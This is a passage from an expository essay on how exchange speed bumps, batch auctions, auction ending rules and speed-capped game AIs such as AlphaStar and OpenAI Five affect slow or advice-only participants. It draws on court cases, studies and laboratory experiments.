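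The protection is also narrow. A one-cent change is enough when the whole market is moving by a cent, but if news makes the share worth $50.10, an offer at $50.01 is still a bargain for whoever arrives first. The signal also relies entirely on prices at other exchanges, so it can't help a person who takes an hour to read a company's accounts while a rival's AI system reads them in seconds and trades on them.

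People who trade against displayed quotes, instead of posting their own, will not notice the extra 350 microseconds, though a quote might occasionally move while their order is in the coil. In the data the SEC used when it approved D-Limit, the signal was on for 0.007% of the trading day for an average stock, so an order sent at a random moment would arrive while it was on about once in 14,000 times. The timing of people's orders isn't completely random, since many respond to the same news as everyone else's, but a person who takes a minute to decide cannot aim for a particular two milliseconds.

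### Approval in 2016

IEX opened as a private trading venue in October 2013 and applied in September 2015 to become a national exchange. That status would legally protect its displayed quotes, so other exchanges could not trade at worse prices while IEX was showing a better one. The protection covered only quotes that execute immediately and automatically, and IEX's opponents argued that quotes behind a deliberate delay did not qualify.

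In *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, IEX co-founder Don Bollerman replied that the New York Stock Exchange had a delay of its own. The exchange offered two kinds of connection, and the older one was slower by roughly 200 to 400 microseconds. When IEX sent its clients' orders there over the older connection, it obtained as little as 84% of the displayed shares, compared with 97% after it switched to the newer one. Bollerman was arguing for his own company, but the comparison shows that a delay too short for a person to perceive can determine who gets the shares.

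The SEC approved the application in June 2016, after reinterpreting "immediate" to allow very short intentional delays. Aldrich and Friedman give the limit as one millisecond, almost three times IEX's delay. Delays within that limit can help machines protect people, but they are far too short for people to react themselves.

### D-Limit and the first Citadel case

For its first few years as an exchange, IEX used its signal only to protect hidden orders. D-Limit extended the protection to displayed orders. The SEC approved it in August 2020, and Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-frequency trading firm, asked a federal appeals court in Washington to overturn the decision. The court refused on 29 July 2022.

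Judge Walker (2022), in *Citadel Securities LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, relied mainly on the timing of trades. For an average stock, the signal was on for about 1.64 seconds a day, but 24% of the trading in IEX's displayed orders took place in that time. In additional IEX data for early 2020, the signal was on for longer and the share of trading was similar.

| Data | Share of the day with signal on | Seconds per day | Share of displayed trading | Trading rate compared with the daily average |
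|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main figure in the case | 0.007% | 1.6 | 24% | about 3,400 times |
| January 2020 | 0.026% | 6 | 24.4% | about 940 times |
| March 2020 | 0.125% | 29 | 22% | about 180 times |

In all three rows, trading was far more intense while the signal was on. The SEC inferred that fast firms were picking off stale quotes, since few others could time their orders so precisely. Citadel suggested that big investors could also cause this pattern. They often buy from every exchange at once, and those purchases can themselves make the price crumble and turn on the signal. Trading would then bunch in the same milliseconds without any latency arbitrage.

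The SEC replied that brokers can avoid this by sending their orders to IEX slightly earlier, so that their orders reach all the exchanges at the same time, and the court accepted that answer. The court also accepted that orders Citadel attributed to its retail customers could involve latency arbitrage, because Citadel trades with those customers itself and then chooses when and how to trade on exchanges. The SEC said the pattern was just as clear in data that excluded Citadel's trades.

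The SEC's inference is plausible, but the 24% figure doesn't show how much of the bunching was arbitrage. An analyst would need to know who placed each order and why to distinguish a fast firm picking off a stale quote from a pension fund whose own purchase moved the price. The court only had to find that the SEC's conclusion was reasonable.

Citadel also pointed out that the SEC had rejected a four-millisecond delay proposed by another exchange, Cboe EDGA. That delay applied only to people trading against quotes, whereas IEX's coil delays everyone. The court added that nobody in the case had called latency arbitrage illegal; the question was whether IEX could offer traders a way to avoid it.

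### Have markets improved?

Edwin Hu, an economist at the SEC, studied how trading changed when IEX became an exchange. According to Markets Media's *SEC's Hu Says IEX Helps Market Quality* (2018), he tested whether trading costs changed more in shares where IEX already handled a large part of the trading, since its delay was most likely to matter there. In those shares, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Prices also reflected new information faster across the market, though IEX's own contribution remained small. The study expressed Hu's views, not the SEC's.

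These results fit the theory that market makers charge less when fast traders exploit them less. But IEX had used the same delay since 2013. Its legal status and the protection of its displayed quotes changed in 2016, so Hu's comparison measures the effect of bringing a delayed market into the national system, not of adding a delay to an existing market. Hu also examined 28 stocks for which IEX stopped displaying quotes, and found no change in trading costs or in how well prices reflected information.

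Peng and colleagues measured adverse selection directly, using public records of trades and quotes from January to March 2017 to compare IEX with nine other large exchanges. A trader who posts a quote suffers adverse selection when the price falls just after the trader buys or rises just after the trader sells. For shares of small and medium-sized companies, IEX was among the exchanges with the least adverse selection. For shares of large companies, IEX did better than most exchanges when the researchers measured the price within five seconds of a trade, but not consistently over longer periods.

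That is roughly what one would expect from a delay that protects against price changes already under way at other exchanges. It does little against a trader who has worked out something the market will learn a minute later. An advice-only actor should therefore expect protection from the fastest firms, but not from better-informed ones.

A comparison between exchanges can't show that the delay caused the difference, because IEX also had unusual customers. Aldrich and Friedman obtained IEX's records for December 2016 and found that brokerage firms, which trade for clients, accounted for more than 70% of the volume they analysed. Other exchanges typically had a more even split between brokers and firms trading for themselves. About 80% of the IEX volume came from hidden orders. If the fastest traders prefer other exchanges, adverse selection on IEX will be low regardless of the delay, although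 the delay may be one reason they stay away.

### Better prices, longer queues

Aldrich and Friedman also modeled how automatic repricing affects a market. In their model, a share's true value jumps up or down at random times. Market makers post quotes, and fast traders called snipers try to trade against those quotes when they become stale. Ordinary investors choose between a market order, which trades at once but at a worse price, and a pegged order, which waits in a queue at the midpoint and gets a better price if someone trades with it.

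When the exchange protects pegged orders from snipers, more investors use them. Snipers then have fewer orders to exploit, so the number of snipers per market maker falls. Investors pay less per trade, and shares sell at prices closer to their true value. But the queue of pegged orders grows, so investors in it wait longer to trade. These results hold for a wide range of assumptions about how impatient investors are and how often the shares' value jumps, though some weaken or reverse in particular cases.

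Because orders are priced in whole cents, a trader cannot get ahead by offering a thousandth of a cent more. Many orders therefore tie at the same price, which makes their place in the queue matter more. Exchanges fill displayed orders before hidden ones, and within each group they fill the earliest first. A hidden pegged order waits behind every displayed order at its price, even those that arrived later.

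This trade-off suits many advice-only actors. A fund that has spent an hour deciding to buy a share usually loses little by waiting a few more seconds for a seller. But a protected order that nobody accepts is no use to someone who has to trade immediately.

### Extending the delay to options

IEX next applied its method to options. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price by a set date. American exchanges list about 11,000 shares but around 1.5 million options, because each share can have options with many combinations of price and date. When one share's price moves, a market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of option quotes. Market makers account for more than 99% of the orders and quotes waiting on options exchanges, so almost everyone who trades options depends on them.

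The new exchange, IEX Options, has the same delay as the share market but a different protection, software that IEX calls the Options Risk Parameter. It monitors option prices on eleven other exchanges. When an option's price is far enough out of line with the price of the underlying share, the software predicts that the option's price is about to change and identifies quotes on IEX that would lose money as a result. IEX says each market maker decides in advance whether the software should cancel such a quote or move it to the predicted price.

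Only market makers registered with the exchange can use this protection. No person can keep thousands of options quotes up to date by hand, so the protection directly helps firms whose automated systems are slightly slower than the fastest. An investor who relies on advice and clicks to buy an option benefits only if those firms offer better prices in response.

Another part of the design does help such an investor directly. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025), when orders are at the same price, IEX fills those of certain customers first and mostly divides the remaining contracts in proportion to order size. Arriving a microsecond earlier therefore matters much less than in the share market. Some older options exchanges use similar rules without a coil.

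### Citadel's objections

The SEC approved IEX Options on 18 September 2025, and Citadel challenged the decision in October. As the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains, Citadel could bring the case to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court for the south-eastern United States, because its headquarters are now in Miami. The court ruled unanimously against Citadel on 29 May 2026, although many companies consider it more receptive to challenges against regulators than the one in Washington.

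Citadel argued that nobody had shown latency arbitrage to be a problem in options. IEX had no equivalent of the 24% figure this time, because its options exchange had not opened. The SEC relied instead on its experience with shares and on letters from the industry. Five market makers wrote that latency arbitrage was common and costly. One was spending at least $10 million a year to reduce it, and another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. IEX added that the number of options market makers had fallen over ten years while the gap between buying and selling prices had nearly doubled.

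Judge Rosenbaum held that the law does not require statistics and that Citadel had offered no evidence to the contrary. The evidence satisfied the court, but it is weaker than the evidence for shares. Firms that lose races have an interest in a rule that stops the racing, and wider gaps between prices can have other causes. Citadel also had an interest, since it handles about 30% of American trading in options on shares.

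The two sides also disagreed about how often the protection would interfere with ordinary customers. IEX calculated that it would affect quotes for well under 0.001% of the trading day on average, or less than a quarter of a second. For some options the figure was as high as 0.2%, or about 47 seconds. Citadel wanted to know what proportion of orders would be affected, because customers may well trade options most actively when the underlying stock is moving. The court called that possibility "not inconceivable" but found no evidence for it. The SEC's own trading records grow by more than 400 billion entries a day, and the court did not require the agency to search them for the answer within the 90 days the law allows for such a decision.

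Citadel complained that the rule unfairly favours one group of sophisticated firms. It protects a market maker when a stale quote is about to lose money, but lets the quote trade when a price change would make it more profitable. Citadel said this would "subsidize market makers that decline to modernize" their technology. Nobody denied that the rule treats market makers differently, and Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* notes that the SEC had acknowledged the direct benefit to some of them. The court replied that the law forbids only unfair discrimination. Market makers must quote prices continuously in a great many options, so they face a risk that other traders don't, and the SEC expected everyone to gain from the better prices market makers could then offer.

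Citadel also objected that customers would see a price, send an order, and have it go unfilled because IEX had moved or cancelled the quote before the order arrived. Citadel compared this to "backing away", when a dealer refuses to honour a price after someone has accepted it. The court disagreed, because an order doesn't reach the exchange until it leaves the coil. If the quote has gone by then, the customer hasn't accepted it, and the same thing happens on any exchange when a market maker cancels a quote before an order arrives.

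This answers the legal charge, but the customer's order still goes unfilled. The SEC argued that the overall share of unfilled orders is a misleading measure, because a protection that works will also leave arbitrage orders unfilled. That is true, but for the same reason we can't tell from the overall share whether ordinary customers lose out. Separate figures for their orders could show this, but the court did not insist on them.

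The court described its review as "exceedingly deferential". Judge Rosenbaum wrote that it had to decide only whether the SEC's view of competition was reasonable, not whether it was the best reading of the evidence. The two Citadel cases therefore establish that regulators may allow a protected delay, but they are weaker evidence that the delay does what IEX promises.

### Since the launch

IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026, according to OCC (2026), the company that settles American options trades. IEX planned to add options in six groups that month, so the full exchange has been trading for only a few weeks. There are no results yet on prices or unfilled orders, and IEX's published business figures cover only its share market.

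IEX has grown in that market. The court put its share of American stock trading at about 3%, and used this to dismiss Citadel's warning that other exchanges could not compete with a protected delay. IEX reports that its share was 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, or 8.6% of trading on exchanges. Trading in its displayed orders, the kind that D-Limit protects, was more than five times as high as in June 2024. The growth suggests that many traders are willing to wait 350 microseconds, but it doesn't prove that the coil works, because brokers also choose an exchange for its fees and service.

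## Trading rules that remove the reward for arriving first

IEX's software moves a slow trader's order before a faster firm can reach it, but firms still profit from reaching stale quotes first elsewhere. Exchanges and economists have looked for rules that make arriving first less profitable.

An equal delay for everyone doesn't remove the reward for arriving first, because whoever would have arrived first still does. NYSE American copied IEX's 350-microsecond delay in July 2017, although its sister exchange, the New York Stock Exchange, had opposed IEX's application the year before, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Proposes 350-Microsecond Speed Bump for NYSE American*. Like IEX, NYSE American let hidden pegged orders reprice without the delay. It dropped the delay in 2019.

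### Toronto's exemption for market makers

The Toronto exchange TSX Alpha introduced an asymmetric delay in September 2015. The exchange held most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds, but market makers who paid a higher fee could post and cancel quotes above a minimum size without waiting.

Suppose a pension fund wants more shares than any one exchange has on offer, so its broker's software sends orders to several exchanges at once. The orders trade immediately everywhere except on Alpha, which delays them. A market maker on Alpha sees the other trades, guesses that more buying is coming, and cancels its offer before the fund's order gets through.

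In *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), Chen, Foley and colleagues found this pattern in 232 Canadian shares. Before the change, a trader whose order was big enough to use up all the shares offered at the best price obtained 85% of those displayed on Alpha, compared with 34% afterward. Large orders of this kind, spread over several exchanges, fell from 46% of Alpha's trading to 23%, while small orders that one exchange could fill rose from 18% to 46%.

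The fastest market makers on the Alpha exchange gained most. Small investors' orders usually still went through, and their brokers collected a rebate that Alpha introduced at the same time. Funds with large orders lost. Market makers on other exchanges also lost, because they now traded with more of the well-informed buyers and sellers that Alpha's market makers avoided.

Slow market makers on Alpha also earned 0.65 cents less per share than slow market makers on CX-2, a rival exchange with almost the same fees. Fast market makers earned 0.49 cents more per share than slow ones on CX-2, and 1.61 cents more on Alpha. The delay made speed less useful for picking off quotes but more useful for withdrawing them.

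Alpha also changed its fees that day, and a rule requiring brokers to respect its quotes stopped applying. Chen and colleagues argue that the delay mattered most, because Alpha and CX-2 performed almost identically whenever Alpha displayed no exempt quotes.

They also concluded that trading became more expensive across the market. A study by Canada's investment industry regulator and the Bank of Canada found no such increase in costs. But one critic, writing to the SEC about a later proposal, pointed out that the study had found higher costs for some investment funds.

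Alpha's delay caused problems partly because its length was random. With a fixed delay, a broker can send its order to the delayed exchange slightly early so that all its orders arrive together, as the SEC suggested for IEX. Alpha has since switched to a fixed delay of one millisecond, according to TSX (2023).

### The American proposals

The Chicago Stock Exchange wanted a 350-microsecond delay only for orders that trade against existing quotes, according to WatersTechnology's *Debate Rages on Over Chicago Stock Exchange's Speed Bump*. A revised version exempted only approved market makers who accepted stricter duties to post quotes. SEC staff approved this version on 18 October 2017, but the commissioners put it on hold eight days later, and it never took effect.

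Cboe's EDGA exchange proposed its four-millisecond delay in 2019 because stock index futures prices in Chicago often move just before share prices in New Jersey. The delay would have cancelled the advantage of firms that receive news of these moves by microwave. A microwave link carries the news in about 4.0 milliseconds and an ordinary fibre link in about 7.75, so those firms have more than three and a half milliseconds to trade against outdated quotes before a market maker using fibre can react.

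Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities, BlackRock Win Battle Over Stock Speed Bump* lists opponents of Cboe EDGA's proposed speed bump who seldom agree, including the fund manager BlackRock and groups representing mutual funds, hedge funds and high-frequency traders. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020 in its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGA Exchange, Inc.; Order Disapproving Proposed Rule Change*.

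Cboe had not shown that its market makers used the slower fibre, and it did not explain why it had chosen the six securities in its charts. The delay would also have applied to every share, including those with no related futures contract in Chicago. News travels between New Jersey's data centres in far less than four milliseconds, so market makers could have used the spare time to watch for trades on nearby exchanges and cancel their quotes, as they did on Alpha. The proposal would not have required them to offer better prices in return.

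The SEC also worried about slower people who post quotes. Anyone unable to cancel a quote within four milliseconds would have remained exposed to latency arbitrage, and might have borne its full cost once faster market makers could avoid it. This group would include an advice-only investor, since pressing a button takes about fifty times as long. Cboe replied that such investors could use orders that the exchange reprices automatically, or their brokers' algorithms. The SEC found no evidence of what those algorithms cost or how well they worked. Six months later, the SEC approved IEX's D-Limit order, which protects people who have no fast equipment.

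Greenwich Associates' *A Case for Asymmetric Speed Bumps in U.S. Equities* (2018) argues that asymmetric delays let firms post quotes without spending millions of dollars to gain a few milliseconds. The document's links point to a client folder named XTX, and a trading firm of that name later supported Cboe's plan, so the paper is best read as advocacy. Regulators elsewhere have been more willing to allow such delays. In June 2019, Eurex began adding a delay of one or three milliseconds to orders that trade against quotes for some French and German share options. By February 2022, it had extended the rule to all its share and index options.

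Nasdaq avoided the argument over fairness by making its delay voluntary. In 2017 it introduced an order type that waited half a second before it could trade, and then traded only with other orders of the same type. Investors willing to wait could use it to avoid trading with firms that relied on being a few microseconds ahead. But these orders were hidden, so nobody could tell whether there was anyone to trade with.

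### An experiment with students

Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so Mariana Khapko and Marius Zoican studied it in a laboratory, in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* They recruited 56 management students at the University of Toronto in September 2019 and put nearly all of them in groups of three. In each round, a computer acting as market maker offered something worth 100 coins for nothing, as if by mistake. The student whose order arrived first won the 100 coins, unless the computer had already cancelled the offer, which took five seconds on average.

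Students could pay to speed up their orders. Each had a budget of 10 or 20 coins per round and kept whatever they didn't spend. An order took five seconds on average if the student spent nothing. Spending the whole budget reduced this average to 2, 1.25 or 0.5 seconds, depending on the group. A coin was worth half a Canadian dollar, and each student was paid for one round chosen at random.

After four practice rounds, the students played 28 that counted. Four had no delay. The other 24 covered every combination of delay length (one, three or five seconds), timing (fixed or random), two budgets, and whether the delay applied to the computer.

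| Delay | Average share of budget spent on speed |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| Everyone delayed, fixed | 75.1% |
| Everyone delayed, random | 71.1% |
| Computer exempt, fixed | 60.3% |
| Computer exempt, random | 58.7% |

An equal fixed delay did not change spending. Spending fell slightly with an equal random delay, but that could have been chance. When the computer was exempt from the delay, spending fell by about a fifth.

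The researchers' model explains the difference. Let s be the rate at which a student's order tends to arrive (one divided by its average time in seconds), R the combined rate of that student's rivals, and c the rate at which the computer cancels, here 0.2 per second. If a fixed delay of D seconds exempts the computer, the student wins with probability

e^(−cD) × s/(s + R + c).

If the computer is delayed too, the first factor disappears and D no longer matters. If the computer is exempt and the delay is five seconds, the factor is e^(−1), or about 0.37, so both the student's chance of winning and the benefit of extra speed fall by almost two-thirds. Spending fell by about a sixth when the delay rose from one second to five, but students still spent more than half their budgets because they were racing one another as well as the computer.

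The model also predicted that an equal random delay would encourage spending, since a fast student might gain from a rival's bad luck, but the students did not behave that way. They were a small group playing for modest sums over two and a half hours, so real firms may respond differently. However, the result for equal delays also follows from simple arithmetic.

### Why getting faster doesn't end the race

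In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim trace the problem to continuous trading, in which exchanges usually handle messages one at a time. Suppose six firms are equally fast, and one of them has posted a quote that news has just made stale. That firm tries to cancel the quote while the other five try to trade against it. Each is equally likely to be first, so the quote's owner loses the race five times out of six.

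If every firm becomes ten times faster, the race ends sooner but the prize stays the same, because it depends on how far and how often prices jump. Budish and colleagues compared the prices of the S&P 500 future in Chicago and the index fund SPY in New York. In 2005, traders typically took 97 milliseconds to close a gap between the two prices. By 2011 they took 7 milliseconds, but the typical profit per trade had hardly changed. The researchers valued this one opportunity at about $75 million a year.

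Aquilina and colleagues measured races in the shares of the 350 largest British companies, using London data that covered 43 trading days and 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two traders competed for the same share at the same price, at least one failed, and the second message came too soon after the first to be a response to it, with a maximum gap of 500 microseconds.

Each of the hundred largest shares had about one race per minute, or 537 a day. Half of all races were decided by 46 microseconds or less. In about 4% of all races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of variations inside the exchange's computers. Races in one of these large shares took up 0.043 seconds of an average day but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

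Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the trading against stale quotes, but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were traded against. Slower traders had posted the other 58%.

The average race was worth only about £2. The cost came to 0.0053% of all trading outside races, or £53 for every £1 million traded. The researchers estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. They put the total cost of latency arbitrage at about £60 million a year in Britain and, much less certainly, $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. These losses hardly matter to a small advice-only investor. A large fund would notice them, though a single bad decision could easily cost it more.

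### A batch of one second

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. At the end of each short interval, the exchange finds the single price at which the number of shares people want to buy matches the number on sale.

Suppose an advice-only investor has offered 100 shares at $100.02 each, and public news makes them worth $100.10 each. Two automated firms want to buy all 100. Firm A's order reaches the exchange 10 microseconds after the news, and firm B's after 15.

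In continuous trading, A buys the shares at $100.02 and makes $8, while B gets nothing. If B then buys faster equipment and cuts its time to 5 microseconds, B will make the next $8, but the investor loses in either case.

Now suppose the exchange matches orders once a second.

| When the news breaks | Whose orders reach this batch | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 microseconds before the close | A and B | The firms bid against each other and the price approaches $100.10 |
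| Between 15 and 10 microseconds before the close | Only A | A can still buy at or near $100.02 |
| Less than 10 microseconds before the close | Neither | Both firms compete in the next batch |

If both firms are in the batch and A bids $100.02, B can win by bidding $100.03. A then has the same reason to bid higher, and they can keep raising their bids until almost no profit is left. Because the two firms together want 200 shares and only 100 are for sale, the investor gets a price near $100.10 without doing anything.

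A's extra speed matters only if the news breaks in one five-microsecond window, which happens one time in 200,000. The advantage was worth $8 per race and is now worth four thousandths of a cent on average.

This protection comes from competition between the fast firms, so the investor needs no time to react. It fails if only one firm has the information, because no other firm will bid up the price and the investor still sells too cheaply. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2020) presents a model in which faster trading brings more firms into each auction. The added competition can make a batch auction safer for slow traders.

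Batch auctions held every second don't help people profit from news themselves, because someone who needs a minute to decide arrives about 60 auctions late. Such a person would need intervals of several minutes, which other investors may not accept.

*Experiments in high-frequency trading* (Aldrich and López Vargas, 2019) supports the basic idea with a laboratory market in which participants could pay for faster connections. Under batch auctions, participants spent less on speed and picked off fewer stale quotes than in continuous trading, and trading costs were lower. But exchanges that sell fast connections have little reason to adopt batch auctions unless forced to.

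### Last-second bids on eBay and Amazon

Online auctions raise the same problem on a timescale that people can follow. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, published in 2002, the economists Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared eBay with Amazon, which also ran auctions then. eBay ended each auction at a fixed time. Amazon extended an auction after any late bid until ten minutes had passed without a new one.

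The sites were otherwise similar. A bidder could enter the most they were willing to pay, and the site would bid for them, going only as high as necessary, so in principle nobody had to watch the clock. But some people entered low bids and raised them only when outbid. On eBay, a rival could beat them by bidding too late for them to respond. Experts who bid late also stopped others from learning from their bids, for instance that an antique was genuine.

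Roth and Ockenfels looked at 240 auctions of computers and antiques on each site. On eBay, 89 auctions received a bid in the last minute, and 29 in the last ten seconds. On Amazon, only one bid came in the last minute before the scheduled end. Experienced bidders tended to bid later than beginners on eBay but not on Amazon, which suggests that the experienced bidders had learned what each rule rewarded.

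The gap in late bidding could have arisen because the two sites attracted different kinds of people. Roth and Ockenfels therefore ran a laboratory experiment with Dan Ariely in which only the rules differed, and the difference in ending rules was enough to produce the gap.

Amazon's auction rule gives people time to think. If a program bids in the last second, a human rival has ten minutes to reply, which is enough even for someone who spends 233 seconds checking an AI's advice. The program can respond immediately, but its bid gives the human another ten minutes. But nobody knows when the auction will end, and a person who is asleep can still lose to a late bid unless they entered their true maximum in advance.

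The same rule could improve the auctions that follow trading halts. If any late order that moved the price extended the auction by a few minutes, people could respond even to last-minute news. However, a trader might then submit orders just to keep the market closed.

### Which designs help a slow participant

The best choice for an advice-only actor depends on what it is trying to do.

| Aim | Design that helps | Condition |
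|---|---|---|
| Leave an order waiting without losing to faster firms | Short batch auction | At least two fast firms know the news and compete for the shares |
| Buy a small number of shares at the displayed price | Asymmetric delay | Market makers pass on some of their savings as better prices |
| Buy a large number of shares across several exchanges | Fixed delay rather than a random one | The broker can time its orders to arrive together |
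| Act on public news | Batch auction lasting minutes | The decision cycle fits into the time left before the close |
| Bid for a single item | Auction that extends after late bids | Someone is available to reply, and the sale can wait |

An asymmetric delay is the riskiest of these for a slow actor that posts its own quotes. The delay helps only if software can cancel those quotes within a few milliseconds. Even the longest delay that Khapko and Zoican list, a proposal by the broker Interactive Brokers for up to 200 milliseconds, is shorter than the time a person takes to press a button. Without software to cancel its quotes, an advice-only actor would do better to trade against other people's quotes on an exchange like Alpha and post its own somewhere else.

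## Games in which the machine is slowed or only advises

Researchers who build game-playing programs sometimes slow them down because winning by fast clicking proves little about judgement. Their results show how much of a machine's advantage remains when it reacts about as slowly as a person. Correspondence chess is closer to a case where the machine only advises, since players have days for each move and may consult a chess program.

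### AlphaStar's first matches

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight, without taking turns. Professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the program of that name beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. The company made the matches public in January 2019. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* points out that TLO was not playing his usual race, one of three that each need different tactics.

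AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took an average of 350 milliseconds to act on what it observed. DeepMind concluded that the program won because it made better decisions, not because it clicked or reacted faster.

Critics objected that an average hides bursts. A program could make 100 precise moves in a four-second battle, do nothing for 18 seconds, and still average fewer than 280 actions per minute. Human averages also include many wasted clicks, and TLO's keyboard settings repeated commands rapidly. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note accepting that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. These faster bursts weaken the company's conclusion but don't refute it, since nobody replayed the matches without them.

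AlphaStar received data on every visible unit at once, while a human has to move a camera around the map. DeepMind spent seven days training a new version that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it. One game against a half-trained prototype isn't enough to tell whether the camera caused the loss.

### AlphaStar with a speed limit

Later in 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) described a version with stricter limits, which the team had worked out with professional players and the game's publisher.

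| Constraint | Setting |
|---|---|
| Rate of action | At most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates |
| Delay between observing and acting | About 110 milliseconds |
| Time between observations | 370 milliseconds on average, sometimes several seconds |
| View | A movable camera, as for human players |

If AlphaStar observed the game exactly every 370 milliseconds, it would register a surprise attack after 185 milliseconds on average and respond 110 milliseconds later. The total would be about 295 milliseconds, compared with the 213 milliseconds in which people can react by pressing a button. AlphaStar's true average is longer because the gaps between its observations vary.

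Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun (*We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*) that further caps over longer periods kept the average rate reasonable. By the game's count, AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on the race it played, while human players averaged between 234 and 317. AlphaStar's peak rates were also lower.

This version played anonymously against people on the game's public server, with 30 final games for each race. It rated above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players in Europe. TLO, who had lost 5–0 to the earlier version, was rated about 6,335, slightly above AlphaStar's best of 6,275. The comparison is loose, because he had played those games with an unfamiliar race and the program had since changed in several ways, but it fits the idea that speed and the wider view had helped the earlier version.

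When AlphaStar had only learned to imitate human games, it rated above 84% of players. Training against other versions of itself then raised it above 99.8%. It was not allowed to act any faster, so most of the gain must have come from choosing better actions or carrying them out more accurately.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained smaller versions of the program under different speed caps. Much lower caps made it weaker. Higher caps did too, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small battles instead of learning a variety of strategies. A speed limit may therefore push a machine towards better strategy and make it harder for a slower rival to beat.

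### Reaction delays in two other games

Delays hurt a program that was not designed for them. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a program for a fighting game that reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for people. When the researchers added delay, its play got much worse at around 100 to 167 milliseconds, which is still quicker than a human. *At Human Speed* (2018) presents a program trained to make up for the delay through prediction, and it could challenge world-class players even with its reactions slowed to human-like speed.

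In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) made OpenAI Five, a program that controlled a whole team, act on only every fourth frame of the game, partly to bring it closer to human speed. They reported its average reaction time as 217 milliseconds in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, though 3,140 of those wins came because the humans quit. Of more than 3,000 teams, 29 beat it at least once.

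Eight months earlier, in August 2018, the program had lost two games out of three to the professional side Team Secret, then lost to both teams it met at the game's annual championship. All four defeats lasted more than 38 minutes. Early in its training, the program had favoured large battles, which could win a game quickly but left it unable to recover if it fell behind. Quick reactions evidently could not replace planning. From October 2018 it won all 12 of its listed games against professional teams.

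Berner and colleagues later trained a second program from scratch with the final settings, and it beat OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. Both programs had the same limit on reactions, so the second must have been better at something other than reacting quickly.

### What the limits left out

None of these tests isolates speed. OpenAI Five played with 17 of the game's 117 characters and without certain items, which reduced what both sides had to master. It received all the visible information at once, while people had to click around to find it. AlphaStar could select units anywhere on the map, and its data included details that human players have to remember or infer. TLO, who co-authored the AlphaStar paper, thought its control was excellent but not superhuman and that the matches felt fair.

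AlphaStar also benefited from playing anonymously, because opponents could not study its habits and return with a plan. The teams that beat OpenAI Five had a better chance to study its play and plan for it, and a few won repeatedly, bringing its total defeats to 42.

The limits also let AlphaStar act far faster than an advice-only actor could. It could carry out 264 actions in the 60 seconds that such an actor might take over one decision. A cap of this kind is based on how fast a professional player can act, which leaves no time for anyone to read a recommendation before each action.

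Both programs are old. OpenAI ended its training run in April 2019, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so these results are best treated as a minimum for what a slowed machine can do.

### Taking turns

Chess already has a strict speed limit because players alternate moves, so a machine gets exactly one move per human move, however fast it is. Unaided people still lose. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in the last major match of this kind, in 2006, Vladimir Kramnik lost to a program running on an ordinary computer. Today a phone can beat the strongest players. The machine still benefits from its speed because it can examine far more positions on its own clock, which the limit on moves does not prevent.

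In correspondence chess, both players have a great deal of time and can use a machine's help. The rules of the International Correspondence Chess Federation, ICCF (2026), require players to decide their own moves but let them consult chess engines, programs that analyse positions. Players may also use books and databases, including tables that list the correct result for every position with seven or fewer pieces. They may not ask another person for help, except a teammate in a team event.

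Under the standard time limit, each player has 50 days for every ten moves, and a quick reply doesn't reduce the opponent's time. The average of five days per move is long enough to repeat a 233-second check more than 1,800 times. Days beyond the twentieth on a single move count double, and players can take 45 days of leave a year. Moves go through the federation's server, which records the time and ends the game if a player runs out.

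The server enforces the time limits, but it can't detect whether a player chose a move or copied it from an engine. The federation has not tried to remove engines from play. According to ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*, its rules committee discussed a separate rated division without engines, but a majority did not support it.

### Almost every game is a draw

Decisive games have nearly disappeared from the federation's world championship finals.

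| Final | Dates | Draws | Decisive games | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | June 2020 to October 2022 | 119 of 136 | 17, of which one player lost 13 | *32nd ICCF WC statistics* |
| 33rd | November 2022 to August 2025 | 126 of 136 | 10, all because a player died | Tani |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | Every game finished by August 2026, 54% of the total | None | Tani |

The figures for the 32nd final come from a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. Excluding the games of the player who lost 13 times, 116 of 120 games were draws. Ten players shared the next title because each had drawn every game except the one against the former champion who died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Tani's 2026 report of the same title gives the results so far from the current final.

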